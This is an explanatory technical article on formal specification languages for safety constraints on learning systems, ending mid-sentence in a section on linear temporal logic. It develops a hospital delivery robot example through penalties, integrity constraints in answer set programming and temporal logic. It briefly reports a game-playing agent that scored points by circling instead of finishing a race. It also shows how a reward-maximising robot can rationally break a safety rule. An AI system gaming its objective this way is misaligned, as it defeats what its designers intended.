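# Formal specification languages for safety constraints on learning systems

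## What a formal safety constraint on a learning system is

A formal safety constraint is a rule that forbids certain states or behaviours of a system, written in a language exact enough for a program to decide whether a given state or behaviour breaks it. "Do not endanger patients" is a safety requirement but not a formal one, since no program can apply it as it stands. "While the vehicle is moving, it stays more than half a metre from every obstacle" is much closer to a formal constraint. Engineers have long checked digital circuits and control software against rules of this second kind. More recently, researchers have tried to apply them to learning systems, which get their behaviour from data or experience rather than from a programmer's instructions.

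Most of this work concerns classifiers, reinforcement learners or language-model agents. A classifier assigns one or more labels to an input, such as a camera image. A reinforcement learner chooses actions one after another and adjusts its choices according to a numerical reward. A language-model agent is a large language model (a network trained to continue text) connected to tools such as email, databases or payment systems, so its output can trigger actions.

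### A delivery robot and a moving bed

Hospital delivery robots provide a real example. Toyota's *Coexistence With the In-Hospital Transport Robot Potaro* describes 24 robots that have carried medicines and specimens around Toyota Memorial Hospital in Japan since May 2023. The robots would stop in narrow corridors when they could not pass something large, and staff could not get beds through. Toyota estimates that a robot and a bed need about 2.3 metres to pass each other comfortably, but one of the corridors where this happened is about 2.1 metres wide.

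Potaro finds its way by a stored map and a list of waypoints, and Toyota has given it numerous explicit rules about which corridors to take and where to stop. Suppose a different robot does the same job with a learned controller: a neural network that takes in camera images and laser scans and puts out steering and speed, after training by reinforcement learning in a simulated hospital. The hospital wants it to obey one rule:

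> The robot must not enter a corridor in which a bed is being moved.

### Why the training objective does not contain the rule

An engineer who wants to know whether Potaro will stop at a given door can look up the rule for that door. The learned controller offers nothing to look up. Its behaviour sits in a long list of numbers, the network's weights, and no single weight or group of weights reads "wait for beds". In the simplest case, where the network learns from examples with known answers, Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, write training as a search for the weights $w$ that minimise

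$$L_S(w) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell(w,(x_i,y_i)) + \lambda R(w)$$

Here $x_i$ is one of $m$ training inputs, $y_i$ is the right answer for it, and the loss $\ell$ measures how far off the network's answer is. The last term favours simpler networks. Reinforcement learning replaces the loss with a reward to maximise, but training also pushes one number up or down, and whatever the finished system does about beds is a by-product. A language-model agent contains some readable text, but Barke and Murali (2026) point out in *Agents as Software* that its "program" is scattered across prompts, tools, memories and plans, some of which the agent rewrites as it runs.

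It is tempting to reply that the loss or reward is itself the statement of what the system should do. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, explain why it usually isn't: designers have to write down an objective that is only a simplified proxy for what they want. Their best-known example is a boat in a racing video game that earned the most points by circling a harbour and repeatedly catching fire, without ever finishing the race. (They use "specification" for the objective itself, which is common in machine learning. In formal methods a specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do, separate from the system and from whatever trained it, and a constraint is one item in such a statement.)

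A system can also score well on its objective and break rules that nobody thought to include. In *Machine Learning with Requirements*, Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues (2023) discuss six video models that label road scenes using 41 possible labels, with 243 logical requirements on which labels can go together. At every confidence threshold tested, at least 89% of the predictions broke at least one requirement. One model labelled a single traffic light both red and green. The paper also describes classifiers that predicted a patient's risk of developing diabetes within one year, two years and so on up to ten. The risk can't fall as the period gets longer, yet the neural networks predicted a fall somewhere for over 99% of patients. More accurate models didn't reliably have fewer violations. The random forests had the fewest, although they were the least accurate models at the five-year mark.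 These are failures of consistency more than of safety, and Giunchiglia and colleagues accept that the diabetes case probably does little direct harm. But the examples show fairly clearly that a system may well violate a requirement left out of its objective.

### Penalties, and hard and soft constraints

The obvious repair is to put the rule into the reward, as a fine for breaking it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an agent facing a penalty of −100 for a collision may still choose to collide if it expects more reward elsewhere. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a proposal for governing software agents, works out when this happens, and the calculation carries over to the robot. Say a shortcut leads through a corridor that the robot cannot see into. Taking it earns $G$ in saved time if the corridor is clear. With probability $\epsilon$ a bed is moving there, and the robot pays $M$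 instead. The long way round earns nothing. The shortcut is then worth $(1-\epsilon)G - \epsilon M$ on average, which is positive whenever

$$\epsilon < \frac{G}{G+M}$$

With $G = 1$ and $M = 100$, the threshold is just under 1%. If a bed is moving there one time in two hundred, the policy with the highest reward takes the shortcut every time and breaks the rule on about one trip in two hundred. Raising $M$ to 10,000 lowers the threshold to about one in ten thousand, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Besanson adds that very large penalties make the reward signal numerically difficult to learn from.

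This proves less than it may seem to. If the robot could see the bed, any fine larger than $G$ would make the shortcut a bad choice, so the argument applies to violations that are rare and hard to foresee. Besanson claims only that such cases exist. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) notes that in convex problems (roughly, those where any local optimum is also the global one), a large enough penalty gives exactly the same solution as a strict rule, provided some solution satisfies the rule. But training a neural network is not a convex problem, and the paper lists no intrinsic guarantees for reinforcement learning without a model of the environment.

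Control engineers therefore write the objective and the constraint separately. The objective is a quantity $J$ to minimise, and the constraint is a condition $g(x_k, u_k) \le 0$, where $x_k$ is the state of the system at step $k$ and $u_k$ is the controller's command. For the robot, $J$ might be delivery time, and $g$ might be a function that is positive exactly when the robot breaks the bed rule. The constraint rules out any command that makes $g$ positive, however much that command would reduce $J$.

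That describes a hard constraint, which rules an outcome out, whereas a soft constraint only penalizes it. For example, in *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a soft constraint on a mobile robot limits the number of crashes per run, while a hard one requires that it never crash into pedestrians. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, add an intermediate level, the probabilistic constraint, which must hold with at least a stated probability $p$.

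As a hard constraint, the bed rule forbids every policy with any chance of meeting a moving bed, so a robot that cannot see round corners would not be allowed to turn one. A hospital would have to give the robot better information, perhaps from cameras in the corridors, or use the middle level and accept some probability of meeting a bed.

### States and traces

A state is a snapshot of everything relevant at one moment, which here means the positions and speeds of the robot and of every bed. A trace is the sequence of states and actions that the system produces as it runs. Some constraints concern single states, such as whether the robot and a moving bed are in the same corridor. But a single state can't show that the robot has just entered a corridor, because it may have been there for ten minutes. To detect an entry, a checker needs either two successive states, with the robot outside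 in the first and inside in the second, or one state and the action the robot is about to take.

Because the hospital's rule says "must not enter", a robot already in the corridor when a bed arrives has not broken it and may stay where it is. Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Library CBF*, simulated almost this situation, with conventional controllers instead of learned ones. The stretchers were as wide as the usable corridor and moved at 3.0 metres per second, slightly above the robot's top speed of 2.85, so stopping left the robot in their path and retreating only delayed the encounter. The robot could avoid them by moving into a side room until they had passed. A method that could plan such manoeuvres completed 86 of 100 trials, while methods with a single fixed retreat completed between 0 and 14. If the hospital's main concern is that beds get through, "must not be in the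 way of" may express it better than "must not enter", though it is much harder to define.

It is also not enough to obey the rule at one moment. A robot travelling at full speed one step from the corridor has not yet broken the rule, but it may no longer be able to stop in time.

### Vocabulary, rule and grounding

A constraint of this kind has three elements. The vocabulary is a set of predicates, which are named true-or-false statements about objects. The robot's rule needs only a few:

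- robot(r), corridor(c) and bed(b) are true when r is a robot, c a corridor and b a bed;
- in(b, c) is true when bed b is in corridor c;
- moving(b) is true when someone is moving bed b;
- enters(r, c) is true when robot r goes into corridor c.

The rule combines the predicates to forbid enters(r, c), in(b, c) and moving(b) from all being true at the same moment, for any robot r, corridor c and bed b. The grounding connects each predicate to something a machine can read, such as a map, a sensor or a database. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) defines the grounding as a labelling function, $\mathcal{L}: \mathcal{S} \to 2^{\mathcal{AP}}$, which maps each state in $\mathcal{S}$ to the set of basic statements from the full list $\mathcal{AP}$ that are true in it. Barke and Murali similarly divide specifications for software agents into an abstract model of what the agent does, a logic, and "atoms"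 that supply the basic concepts.

Nearly all the difficulty is in specifying what the rule's words refer to. The rule itself fits on one line, and a programmer could quickly write the check.

"Enter" could mean that the robot's front edge crosses the doorway, that its centre does, or that its whole body is through. Under the last definition, the robot could sit half in the corridor, blocking a bed, without breaking the rule.

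"Corridor" looks simpler to define because someone can draw a boundary round each corridor on the hospital's floor plan, but that person must decide whether to include the space in front of the lifts and the junctions where two corridors meet. They must also decide whether wide corridors count. The trouble at Toyota's hospital arose where a bed and a robot could not pass each other, so a rule that covers every corridor would also hold the robot back where there is plenty of room. Adding a predicate narrow(c) would fix that but would require another definition.

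"Being moved" is the hardest of them to define. A porter who stops to wait for a lift is still moving the bed in the ordinary sense, even though its speed is zero. A nurse who nudges a parked bed aside to reach a socket is probably not. A speed threshold gets both cases wrong. The hospital's transport records might work better, depending on what they contain. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (Siwek and Świetlicka, 2026) uses a dataset of 33,079 transport requests from the University Medical Center Freiburg, which gives origins, destinations and request times, but not completion times or what the staff were carrying. A program could tell from such records that someone had requested a transport, but not whether it involved a bed or had finished. The word "bed" also leaves out the stretchers in the simulation and the meal carts that Toyota mentions, which block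 corridors too.

For predicates like these, the grounding is often a learned model. *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control* (2026) trains a network to give each safety predicate a value between 0 and 1 from camera images, for example 0.9 for "the robot will collide with this obstacle". If the rule needs a true or false value, someone has to choose the cut-off. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) drops the hand-made list of predicates, which has traditionally taken experts a lot of work to build. Instead, the engineer supplies a reference picture, such as one of a fire, and the constraint is to avoid states that resemble it. This saves labour, but the meaning of the constraint then depends on what counts as resembling the picture.

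Philosophers and computer scientists call the general difficulty the symbol grounding problem, after a 1990 paper by Stevan Harnad. The problem is how a symbol can mean anything without a person to interpret it. In practice, a predicate can have a familiar name but track something else. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) notes that when a system invents its own predicates, their grounding may not match what people intended. Seshia and colleagues think it is very hard, if not impossible, to write a formal specification for a task that imitates human perception, such as recognising a pedestrian. They are more hopeful about specifying whole engineered systems, such as an emergency brake that must always keep a moving car more than a set distance from surrounding objects. That rule is precise, but in operation the brake can act only on objects that the perception network has detected.

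Even with a correct set of sensors, somebody has to decide how to turn events into a trace. Barke and Murali describe a rule that no agent may acquire a resource twice without a release in between. Suppose an agent acquires a file and delegates the work on it to a sub-agent. The run obeys the rule if the log records the first agent's release before the sub-agent starts, but the same run breaks it if the log records the release after the sub-agent finishes. The same problem arises for the robot when a bed comes to rest at about the moment the robot crosses the threshold and two clocks disagree by half a second. A predicate that misses a class of harmful actions leaves a system "auditable against the wrong specification", in Besanson's phrase.

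### What people do with a constraint

Engineers can use a formal constraint in several ways. Testing runs the system on chosen cases and looks for violations. Verification tries to prove that a model of the system satisfies the constraint in every case the model covers. Monitoring watches the real system as it runs and reports when the system breaks the constraint or is about to. Enforcement blocks or replaces an action before it violates the constraint. In Barke and Murali's example of enforcement, a shop's agent tries to refund $127 for an order whose return status is still "not shipped". The monitor blocks the payment, and the agent asks for confirmation of the return instead.

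## Forbidden states written as integrity constraints in logic programs

Databases can block changes in much the same way as the monitor blocked the refund. A database holds facts, and its designers can add integrity constraints, which are conditions that every acceptable state must satisfy. If an update would violate a constraint, the system rejects it and leaves the data unchanged.

Martinenghi (2024), in *Simplified integrity checking for an expressive class of denial constraints*, gives the example of a database of books. The predicate b(I, T) is true when a book with the ISBN I has the title T. No ISBN may have two titles:

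$$\leftarrow b(X,Y) \wedge b(X,Z) \wedge Y \neq Z$$

The formula has nothing to the left of the arrow. Logicians call such a formula a denial, because it describes a situation in order to forbid it. Suppose a librarian adds a book with ISBN i and title t. Checking the denial from scratch would mean comparing every pair of books. But if the data satisfied the denial before the update, only the new entry can violate it, so the database only needs to look for a stored book with ISBN i and a different title. Martinenghi's method derives this shorter test automatically from the constraint and the update. The database can run the test before making the change, which avoids having to undo an invalid update.

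The same simplification applies to the robot's rule. If no robot is breaking it now and one robot asks to enter corridor c, the checker only needs to look for a moving bed in c.

Data can pass such a test and still be false. A database with only one title per ISBN would satisfy the constraint even if every title were wrong.

### Rules that derive and rules that forbid

Denials also appear in logic programming, where a program consists of rules instead of commands. A rule has a head and a body, and the sign `:-` between them means "if". Lifschitz (2019), in *Answer Set Programming*, a textbook, begins with this one:

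```
large(C) :- size(C,S1), size(uk,S2), S1 > S2.
```

Names that start with a capital letter are variables, and commas mean "and". So a country C is large if its population, S1, is greater than the United Kingdom's, S2. Given the 2015 populations of France, Germany, Italy and the UK, a solver (software that works out what follows from the rules) adds two facts, large(france) and large(germany).

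An integrity constraint is a rule with a body but no head:

```
:- go(C), bed(C).
```

Here go(C) means that the robot enters corridor C, and bed(C) means that someone is moving a bed in corridor C. The single predicate bed(C) replaces the three used earlier, to keep the program short. The constraint adds no facts and only removes every candidate state in which its whole body is true.

It is easy to write the wrong kind of rule. *Integrating Description Logics and Relational Databases* compares two systems in which every person must have a social security number. If the requirement is a database constraint, the system rejects a new person who has no number. If it is an ordinary axiom in a knowledge base, the system accepts the person and infers that he or she has some unknown number. For the robot, the equivalent mistake would be to turn "no bed is moving in a corridor that the robot enters"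 into a rule with a head:

```
-bed(C) :- go(C).
```

The minus sign means "it is false that". If nobody has recorded a bed in corridor b, the solver will now conclude that b is clear because the robot is going there.

### The robot's rule as a program

Answer set programming (ASP) is a form of logic programming in which a solver lists every consistent set of facts that the rules and constraints allow. Each of these is an answer set. The robot's problem takes four lines:

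```
corridor(a). corridor(b). corridor(c).
bed(b).
1 { go(C) : corridor(C) } 1.
:- go(C), bed(C).
```

The first two lines are facts. The third is a choice rule that makes the robot enter exactly one corridor. Without the constraint in the last line, the program has three answer sets, one each for go(a), go(b) and go(c). The constraint removes the one with go(b), because bed(b) is also true in it.

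With a learned controller, an engineer can replace the choice rule with whatever the network proposes, say the fact go(b), and run the solver. If there is no answer set, the proposal breaks a constraint and the robot should not carry it out. The check does not depend on how the network arrived at go(b), so it would also work for a hand-written planner or a person with a joystick. Engineers can similarly check a language-model agent's tool calls with Datalog, a simpler logic-programming language whose queries always end with a definite answer on finite data. For a reinforcement learner's actions, they can use ProbLog, which attaches probabilities to facts. Somebody has to write the rules, unless a program learns them from examples, as in inductive logic programming.

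Answer sets have an exact definition, which Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz published in 1988 under the name of stable models. The difficulty is the word "not". In ASP, `not x` is true when the rules give no way of deriving x. Which facts the rules can derive depends on which `not` conditions hold, and that depends in turn on the facts. The definition gets round this by guessing and checking. Eiter, Ianni and Krennwallner, in *Answer Set Programming*, a primer with the same title as Lifschitz's book, explain the procedure, which comes to this:

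1. Guess a set of facts $M$.
2. Delete every rule that has `not x` in its body for some x in $M$.
3. Delete the remaining `not` conditions from the other rules, and call the result $P^M$.
4. Apply the rules of $P^M$, which no longer contain any `not`, until no new facts appear. If the facts are exactly those in $M$, then $M$ is a stable model.

For example, take a program with two rules:

```
go :- not wait.
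wait :- not go.
```

If the guess $M$ is {go}, the procedure deletes the second rule and reduces the first to the fact "go". The result matches the guess, so {go} is stable. By symmetry, {wait} is stable too. The empty guess fails because both rules become facts, so the result is {go, wait}. The guess {go, wait} fails because the procedure deletes both rules, and a stable model contains only facts that some rule supports.

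The definition also explains how a rule with no head can remove anything. Eiter and colleagues treat it as equivalent to a "killing clause":

```
falsity :- not falsity, go(C), bed(C).
```

Suppose a guess contains go(b) and bed(b). If it doesn't contain "falsity", the rule derives "falsity", so the result doesn't match the guess. If the guess does contain "falsity", the procedure deletes the rule and nothing else derives "falsity", so the result again doesn't match. Therefore no stable model can contain both go(b) and bed(b).

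Adding a constraint can therefore remove answer sets but never create one, so an engineer can add a safety constraint to a large program without permitting anything new. This isn't true of ordinary rules and facts. Eiter and colleagues show a program of four rules that gains a second answer set when a fact that already followed from them is added.

### When the bed is missing from the facts

If a camera fails, the program may lack the fact bed(b) even though the bed is still rolling down corridor b. The program then has three answer sets again, including the one with go(b). The constraint hasn't changed, but its body can't be true without a fact about the bed.

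Answer set programming (ASP) makes the closed-world assumption, so whatever a program neither states nor derives counts as false. Janhunen and Niemelä (2016), in *The Answer Set Programming Paradigm*, note that the solver treats the information it gets as complete, even where it may not be. Their example is a dinner seating plan, where the assumption does little harm. If nobody has told the host that two guests dislike each other, the host may as well seat them together. The assumption could do more harm in a robot, where a fact may be missing because a sensor is broken.

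Eiter and colleagues show the remedy with an example from John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. An agent should cross a railway line if no train is approaching. In slightly simplified form, there are two ways to write this:

```
walk :- at_crossing, not train_approaches.
walk :- at_crossing, -train_approaches.
```

The word `not` expresses default negation, which is true whenever the program can't derive that a train is approaching. The minus sign expresses strong negation, which is true only if the program can derive that no train is approaching. With default negation, the agent walks whenever it fails to notice a train. Eiter and colleagues prefer strong negation in critical situations like this one.

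The corresponding constraint for the robot is

```
:- go(C), not -bed(C).
```

This forbids every corridor for which there is no positive record, such as -bed(a), that no bed is moving in it. The two constraints permit the same corridors when the records are complete, but not when some are missing:

| Recorded facts | Permitted by `:- go(C), bed(C).` | Permitted by `:- go(C), not -bed(C).` |
|---|---|---|
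| bed(b), -bed(a), -bed(c) | a, c | a, c |
| -bed(a), -bed(c) | a, b, c | a, c |
| -bed(a) | a, b, c | a |
| none | a, b, c | none |

In the bottom right case the program has no answer set, because the choice rule still requires the robot to go somewhere. Removing the lower limit, so that the rule reads `{ go(C) : corridor(C) } 1.`, lets the robot stay where it is.

Strong negation also reveals when sensors disagree. If one camera reports bed(a) and another reports -bed(a), the program has no answer set.

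The stricter constraint has a price, since a robot with a broken camera will stop. It is also easy to undo by accident. A programmer who is tired of recording every empty corridor might add a default:

```
-bed(C) :- corridor(C), not bed(C).
```

This one-line rule treats a bed as absent whenever there is no record of one, which brings back the closed-world assumption. Strong negation also doesn't help with outdated records. For example, -bed(a) will be out of date if a porter has wheeled a bed in since the last camera image.

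### What it means to satisfy a constraint

The robot's two constraints reflect an older disagreement about what it means for a database to satisfy a constraint. Robert Kowalski and others held that the database and the constraint must be consistent, meaning that together they contain no contradiction. John Lloyd and Rodney Topor, among others, held that the database must entail the constraint, meaning that the constraint follows logically from it. Reiter (1988), in *On Integrity Constraints*, moved away from both accounts, although he had defended entailment four years earlier.

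His counterexample is the rule that every employee must have a social security number:

$$\forall x\,(emp(x) \rightarrow \exists y\; ssn(x,y))$$

Suppose a rule requires every employee to have a number, and the database contains only the fact emp(Mary). The database is consistent with the rule, since Mary may have a number that nobody has entered. But the rule was meant to ensure that the number is entered, so requiring only consistency is too weak. Requiring the database to entail the rule is too strong. An empty database violates nothing, but it doesn't entail the rule because it doesn't rule out employees without numbers.

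Reiter concluded that a constraint concerns the contents of the database and not the world outside. He expressed this with an operator $K$ from a logic by Hector Levesque. Reiter reads $K\varphi$ as "the database knows $\varphi$", which means roughly that $\varphi$ follows from what is in it. The rule becomes

$$\forall x\,(K\,emp(x) \rightarrow \exists y\; K\,ssn(x,y))$$

For every known employee there must now be a known number. The database satisfies the constraint if querying it with this formula returns "yes". The database with Mary's entry violates the constraint and the empty database satisfies it, as they should. If $K$ came before the quantifier on the right-hand side, as in $K\,\exists y\; ssn(x,y)$, it would be enough to know that Mary has a number, without knowing which.

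In this notation, the robot's first constraint is roughly $\neg K(go(C) \wedge bed(C))$, which only rules out cases where the robot is known to go to C and a bed is known to be there. The stricter one is $K\,go(C) \rightarrow K\,\neg bed(C)$, which requires that C be known to have no bed if the robot is known to go there. If the records were complete, the two constraints would agree, and so would the consistency and entailment accounts. A hospital robot rarely has complete records, so someone has to decide which constraint the hospital meant.

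### Constraints on states, actions and permissions

Reiter's examples describe acceptable states, but the hospital's rule is about an action and whether the robot may perform it. Wieringa, Weigand and colleagues (1991), in *The Inheritance of Dynamic and Deontic Integrity Constraints*, separate these cases:

- A static constraint holds in every state. Every bird is warm-blooded.
- A dynamic constraint concerns what actions do. Hiring someone who is not an employee makes that person an employee.
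- A deontic constraint concerns what people may or must do. Anyone who borrows a library book must return it within 30 days.

The library could instead have written that a borrower *necessarily* returns the book within 30 days, but the first late return would then make the database inconsistent. With "must", the database stays consistent, records a violation and can specify the consequence, here a $2 fine. Wieringa and colleagues define the deontic terms through such violations. If $[\alpha]\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds after action $\alpha$, and $V$ marks a violation, then $\alpha$ is forbidden when $[\alpha]V$ is true.

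The bed rule is deontic as well, since the robot is physically able to break it. Suppose its brakes fail and it rolls into corridor b. Then go(b) and bed(b) are both true, and `:- go(C), bed(C).` leaves the program without an answer set just when the robot needs to work out how to get out of the way. A constraint is the right tool for vetting proposed actions. For events that have already happened, ordinary rules work better:

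```
violation(C) :- entered(C), bed(C).
must_leave(C) :- violation(C).
```

Wieringa and colleagues also show how a permission can accidentally cancel a restriction. A university has two rules. A student can enrol in a course if it is not full, and an undergraduate who wants to take a graduate course needs permission as well. A designer might naturally write both as conditions that are sufficient for enrolment. But undergraduates are students, so the first rule then lets them into any graduate course with a free place, with or without permission. The designer should have written conditions that are necessary for enrolment, because necessary conditions add up, whereas each sufficient condition opens another way in. Denials have the right form automatically:

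```
:- enrol(S,C), full(C).
:- enrol(S,C), undergraduate(S), graduate_course(C), not permission(S,C).
```

An enrolment must satisfy both. For the same reason, giving a robot a list of denials is safer than giving it a list of circumstances in which it may enter a corridor.

### Constraints in software agents

Two earlier designs for software agents used integrity constraints in running systems, though the agents' knowledge was written by hand rather than learned. IMPACT, from the University of Maryland, built agents on top of existing programs. A slide titled *Agent Integrity Constraints* gives the general form, a condition followed by a requirement that must hold whenever the condition does. In one example, an agent plans routes by calling other software. Whenever the function route:plan produces a route, the function route:safe must return a safety score above 0.9 for it. A route with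 no score violates this constraint, whereas a denial that forbade scores of 0.9 or less would allow it. In both versions, route:safe alone defines what "safe" means, so the constraint can be no better than that function.

Kakas, Mancarella and colleagues (2014), in *Computational Logic Foundations of KGP Agents*, use constraints to make agents act as well as to hold them back. (KGP stands for knowledge, goals and plan.) Their constraints look like this:

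$$L_1, \ldots, L_n \Rightarrow A_1 \vee \ldots \vee A_m$$

Whenever all the conditions on the left hold, at least one of the statements on the right must hold too. If the right-hand side is just "false", the constraint is a denial, because nothing can make "false" hold. Any other right-hand side can give the agent something to do. KGP agents reason by abduction, which means looking for assumptions that achieve the agent's goals and satisfy its constraints, and the agent's own future actions are among the things it can assume. The robot might have one constraint of each sort:

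$$go(C),\ bed(C) \Rightarrow false$$
$$inside(C),\ bed(C) \Rightarrow move\_aside(C)$$

If a bed arrives in a corridor where the robot already is, the robot can satisfy the second constraint only by adding "move aside" to its plan. The wording "must not enter" does not cover this case.

Kakas and colleagues illustrate reactions with a railway station's agent. A traveller's agent asks it when a train from Rome will arrive, and it refuses the request because it doesn't have the arrival time. After the central office supplies the time, the traveller's agent asks again and gets an answer. The reactive constraints allow the station's agent to reply differently to the same request, depending on what information it has.

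Besides assuming the best or refusing to move, these agents can handle a missing fact by planning to check it. In another example, an agent wants to buy a plane ticket online but doesn't know whether it has an internet connection. It plans the purchase anyway, adds an action to check the connection, and buys the ticket only if the check succeeds. The robot could likewise plan a route through corridor b, check it for a bed, and enter only if it finds none.

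### When the constraints leave nothing

A constraint can remove every answer set, as happened when the robot had to go somewhere and no corridor had a record of being clear. The cause is often harder to see than it was there. Thevapalan and Kern-Isberner (2025), in *Resolving Constraint-Induced Inconsistencies in ASP Using lambda-Extensions*, give a simplified medical example, which in ASP looks roughly like this:

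```
leukaemia :- anaemia, not skin_abnormality.
melanoma  :- lesion, not swollen_nodes.
chemo     :- leukaemia, not immunosuppressed.
immuno    :- melanoma, not autoimmune.
:- chemo, immuno.
```

The first two rules produce suspected diagnoses, the next two recommend chemotherapy or immunotherapy, and the constraint forbids giving both because they may interact badly. This works for most patients. But if the record contains only anaemia and a lesion, the program derives both diagnoses and then both treatments. The constraint removes the only answer set, so the program recommends nothing for a patient who may have two cancers.

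Thevapalan and Kern-Isberner want programs that can't fail in this way for any patient, a property they call robust consistency. They look for groups of rules, one for each condition in a constraint, that could all apply at once, as the two treatment rules could here. They prove that if a program contains no such groups, no patient's record can lead to a violation, as long as the record doesn't itself contain the things the constraint mentions, such as chemotherapy. An engineer can therefore find the problem before using the program on any patients.

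The repair is to add a condition to one of the clashing rules so that they can't apply together:

```
chemo :- leukaemia, not immunosuppressed, not melanoma.
```

The patient now gets only immunotherapy. An algorithm suggests possible conditions and an expert picks one, because which treatment should come first is a medical question.

This repair makes the program consistent for every patient but leaves some treatable patients without a treatment. If a patient has anaemia, a lesion and an autoimmune disorder, the disorder rules out immunotherapy, so the original program recommends chemotherapy and breaks no constraint. The repaired program also rules out chemotherapy, because melanoma is among the suspected diagnoses, so the patient gets neither. Adding `not immuno` instead of `not melanoma` would avoid this problem, but the algorithm takes its suggestions only from the body of the other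 rule.

The method also covers only constraints without default negation. It handles `:- go(C), bed(C).` but not the safer `:- go(C), not -bed(C).`, and Thevapalan and Kern-Isberner leave such cases to future work.

Another response is to give up some of the constraints. In Janhunen and Niemelä's seating plan, friends must share a table and enemies must not, so there is no solution if Alice likes Bob, Bob likes John, and Alice and John dislike each other. The host can instead treat these wishes as soft constraints and ask the solver to satisfy as many as possible. Some methods for debugging logic programs likewise restore consistency by switching constraints off. Giving up constraints is fine when planning a dinner, but a safety constraint is usually the last thing an engineer should switch off. It is better to make sure that some fallback action satisfies every constraint in every state.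 Stopping is the obvious candidate, though it would not have helped the simulated robot in the path of a stretcher.

### Solvers

*clingo*, from the University of Potsdam, is one of the most widely used answer set solvers. It first grounds the program, which here means replacing variables with constants, not connecting predicates to sensors. This turns the robot's constraint into separate constraints for particular corridors. It then searches for answer sets with methods similar to those of solvers for large logical formulas. If the robot's program is saved as `robot.lp`, the command `clingo robot.lp 0` lists all its answer sets.

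DLV, another early solver that is still well known, also grounds the program and then searches. It is particularly suited to rules with alternatives in the head, such as "a component is working or it is not working". Such rules are useful in diagnosis, when an engineer wants to see every combination of faults that would explain the readings.

s(CASP) does not ground the program. It starts from a query, such as go(b), and works backwards through the rules. The result is only the part of an answer set that bears on the query, along with a justification that lists the rules and facts behind it. If somebody has to explain why a robot stopped, that may be more useful than a complete list of answer sets.

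Grounding can make a program very large. A constraint that mentions a robot, a corridor and a bed may need an instance for every combination, so 24 robots, 100 corridors and 300 beds could produce 720,000 instances. As Eiter and colleagues explain, deciding whether a ground program has any answer set is NP-complete, which means roughly that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. But if no predicate in the ground program depends on its own negation, a solver can process it in time proportional to its size. Checking one proposed action will often be this fast, because the controller has already chosen the action and the solver has nothing left to search for.

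Grounding also needs a finite list of constants. A hospital has a limited number of corridors, but there are infinitely many possible distances between a robot and a bed. Janhunen and Niemelä describe extensions of ASP that keep such numerical variables out of the grounding. In one version of the dinner example, the program records when each guest arrives and leaves, so two people who dislike each other can use the same table at different times. A similar constraint could let the robot into corridor b once the bed has left it.

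## Constraints on behaviour over time

A constraint that lets the robot into corridor b once the bed has left it is already a rule about time. Many harms depend on time in a way that no single state shows. If the delivery robot must go through disinfection between an isolation ward and any other ward, a snapshot of it in the second ward doesn't show whether it did. The robot could also hurt someone by bringing a patient the same dose of medicine twice, even though bringing it once is its job. How long something lasts can matter too. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *PROBGUARD*, give the example of a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

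An engineer can handle such cases by adding some history to the state, for instance with a predicate that is true if the robot has gone through disinfection since its last ward. A list of forbidden states is then enough, but the engineer has to decide what history to track and write the code to update it. With a temporal logic, the engineer writes the rule itself, and a program determines what history to track.

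### Safety and liveness

Some rules about time cannot be checked while the system is running. Alpern and Schneider (1985) draw the relevant distinction in *Defining Liveness*. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states (if a program stops, its last state repeats forever) and a property as the set of acceptable executions.

A safety property rules out some "bad thing", and the bad thing has to be irremediable. Let $\sigma$ be an execution, $\sigma_i$ its first $i$ states and $\beta$ any infinite continuation. Then $P$ is a safety property if, for every $\sigma$,

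$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\;\forall \beta:\; \sigma_i\beta \notin P$$

In words, every unacceptable execution has a finite beginning that no continuation can make acceptable. Computer scientists call such a beginning a bad prefix. For the hospital's rule, any trace that ends with the robot entering a corridor where a bed is moving is a bad prefix, because nothing the robot does afterwards can undo the entry.

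A liveness property requires some "good thing" to happen eventually, such as the robot delivering a specimen. Here no beginning is ever hopeless:

$$\forall \alpha\;\exists \beta:\; \alpha\beta \in P$$

where $\alpha$ is any finite sequence of states. Alpern and Schneider add a line from Cicero in a footnote: "While there's life there's hope."

A monitor observes only a finite prefix of a trace. It can report a violation of a safety property as soon as that prefix is a bad prefix. It can never report a violation of a liveness property such as "the robot eventually delivers the specimen", because the specimen may still arrive later. Adding a deadline turns this requirement into a safety property. If the robot must deliver the specimen within 20 minutes, the monitor can report a violation once 20 minutes have passed without a delivery.

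Many rules combine safety and liveness, and Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. On their reading of "until", the rule "the robot stays outside until the bed has gone" requires that the robot not go in before the bed has gone, which is a safety property, and that the bed eventually go, which is a liveness property. A monitor can check only the safety part, and the liveness part depends on the porter moving the bed.

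The definition is limited for moving machines because the continuation $\beta$ can be any sequence of states, including physically impossible ones. A robot going too fast to stop before the corridor has not yet produced a bad prefix, since some continuation has it stopping instantly. Predicting the violation requires a model of how the robot moves as well as the rule.

### The operators of linear temporal logic

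Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed for reasoning about programs in 1977, adds a few operators to "and", "or", "not" and "if":

| Formula | Name | True at a given step if |
|---|---|---|
| $X\varphi$ | next | $\varphi$ holds at the following step |
| $F\varphi$ | eventually | $\varphi$ holds now or at some later step |
| $G\varphi$ | always | $\varphi$ holds now and at every later step |
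| $\varphi\,U\,\psi$ | until | $\psi$ holds now or later, and $\varphi$ holds at every step before that |

Let $robot$ be true when the robot is in corridor b, and $bed$ when someone is moving a bed there. The hospital might choose a strict rule, that the robot is never in the corridor with a bed:

$$G\,\neg(robot \wedge bed)$$

If a porter wheels a bed in while the robot is already there, the robot violates this rule at once, through no fault of its own. A more forgiving rule, which can be called the grace rule, is that once a bed appears, the robot must be out by the next step:

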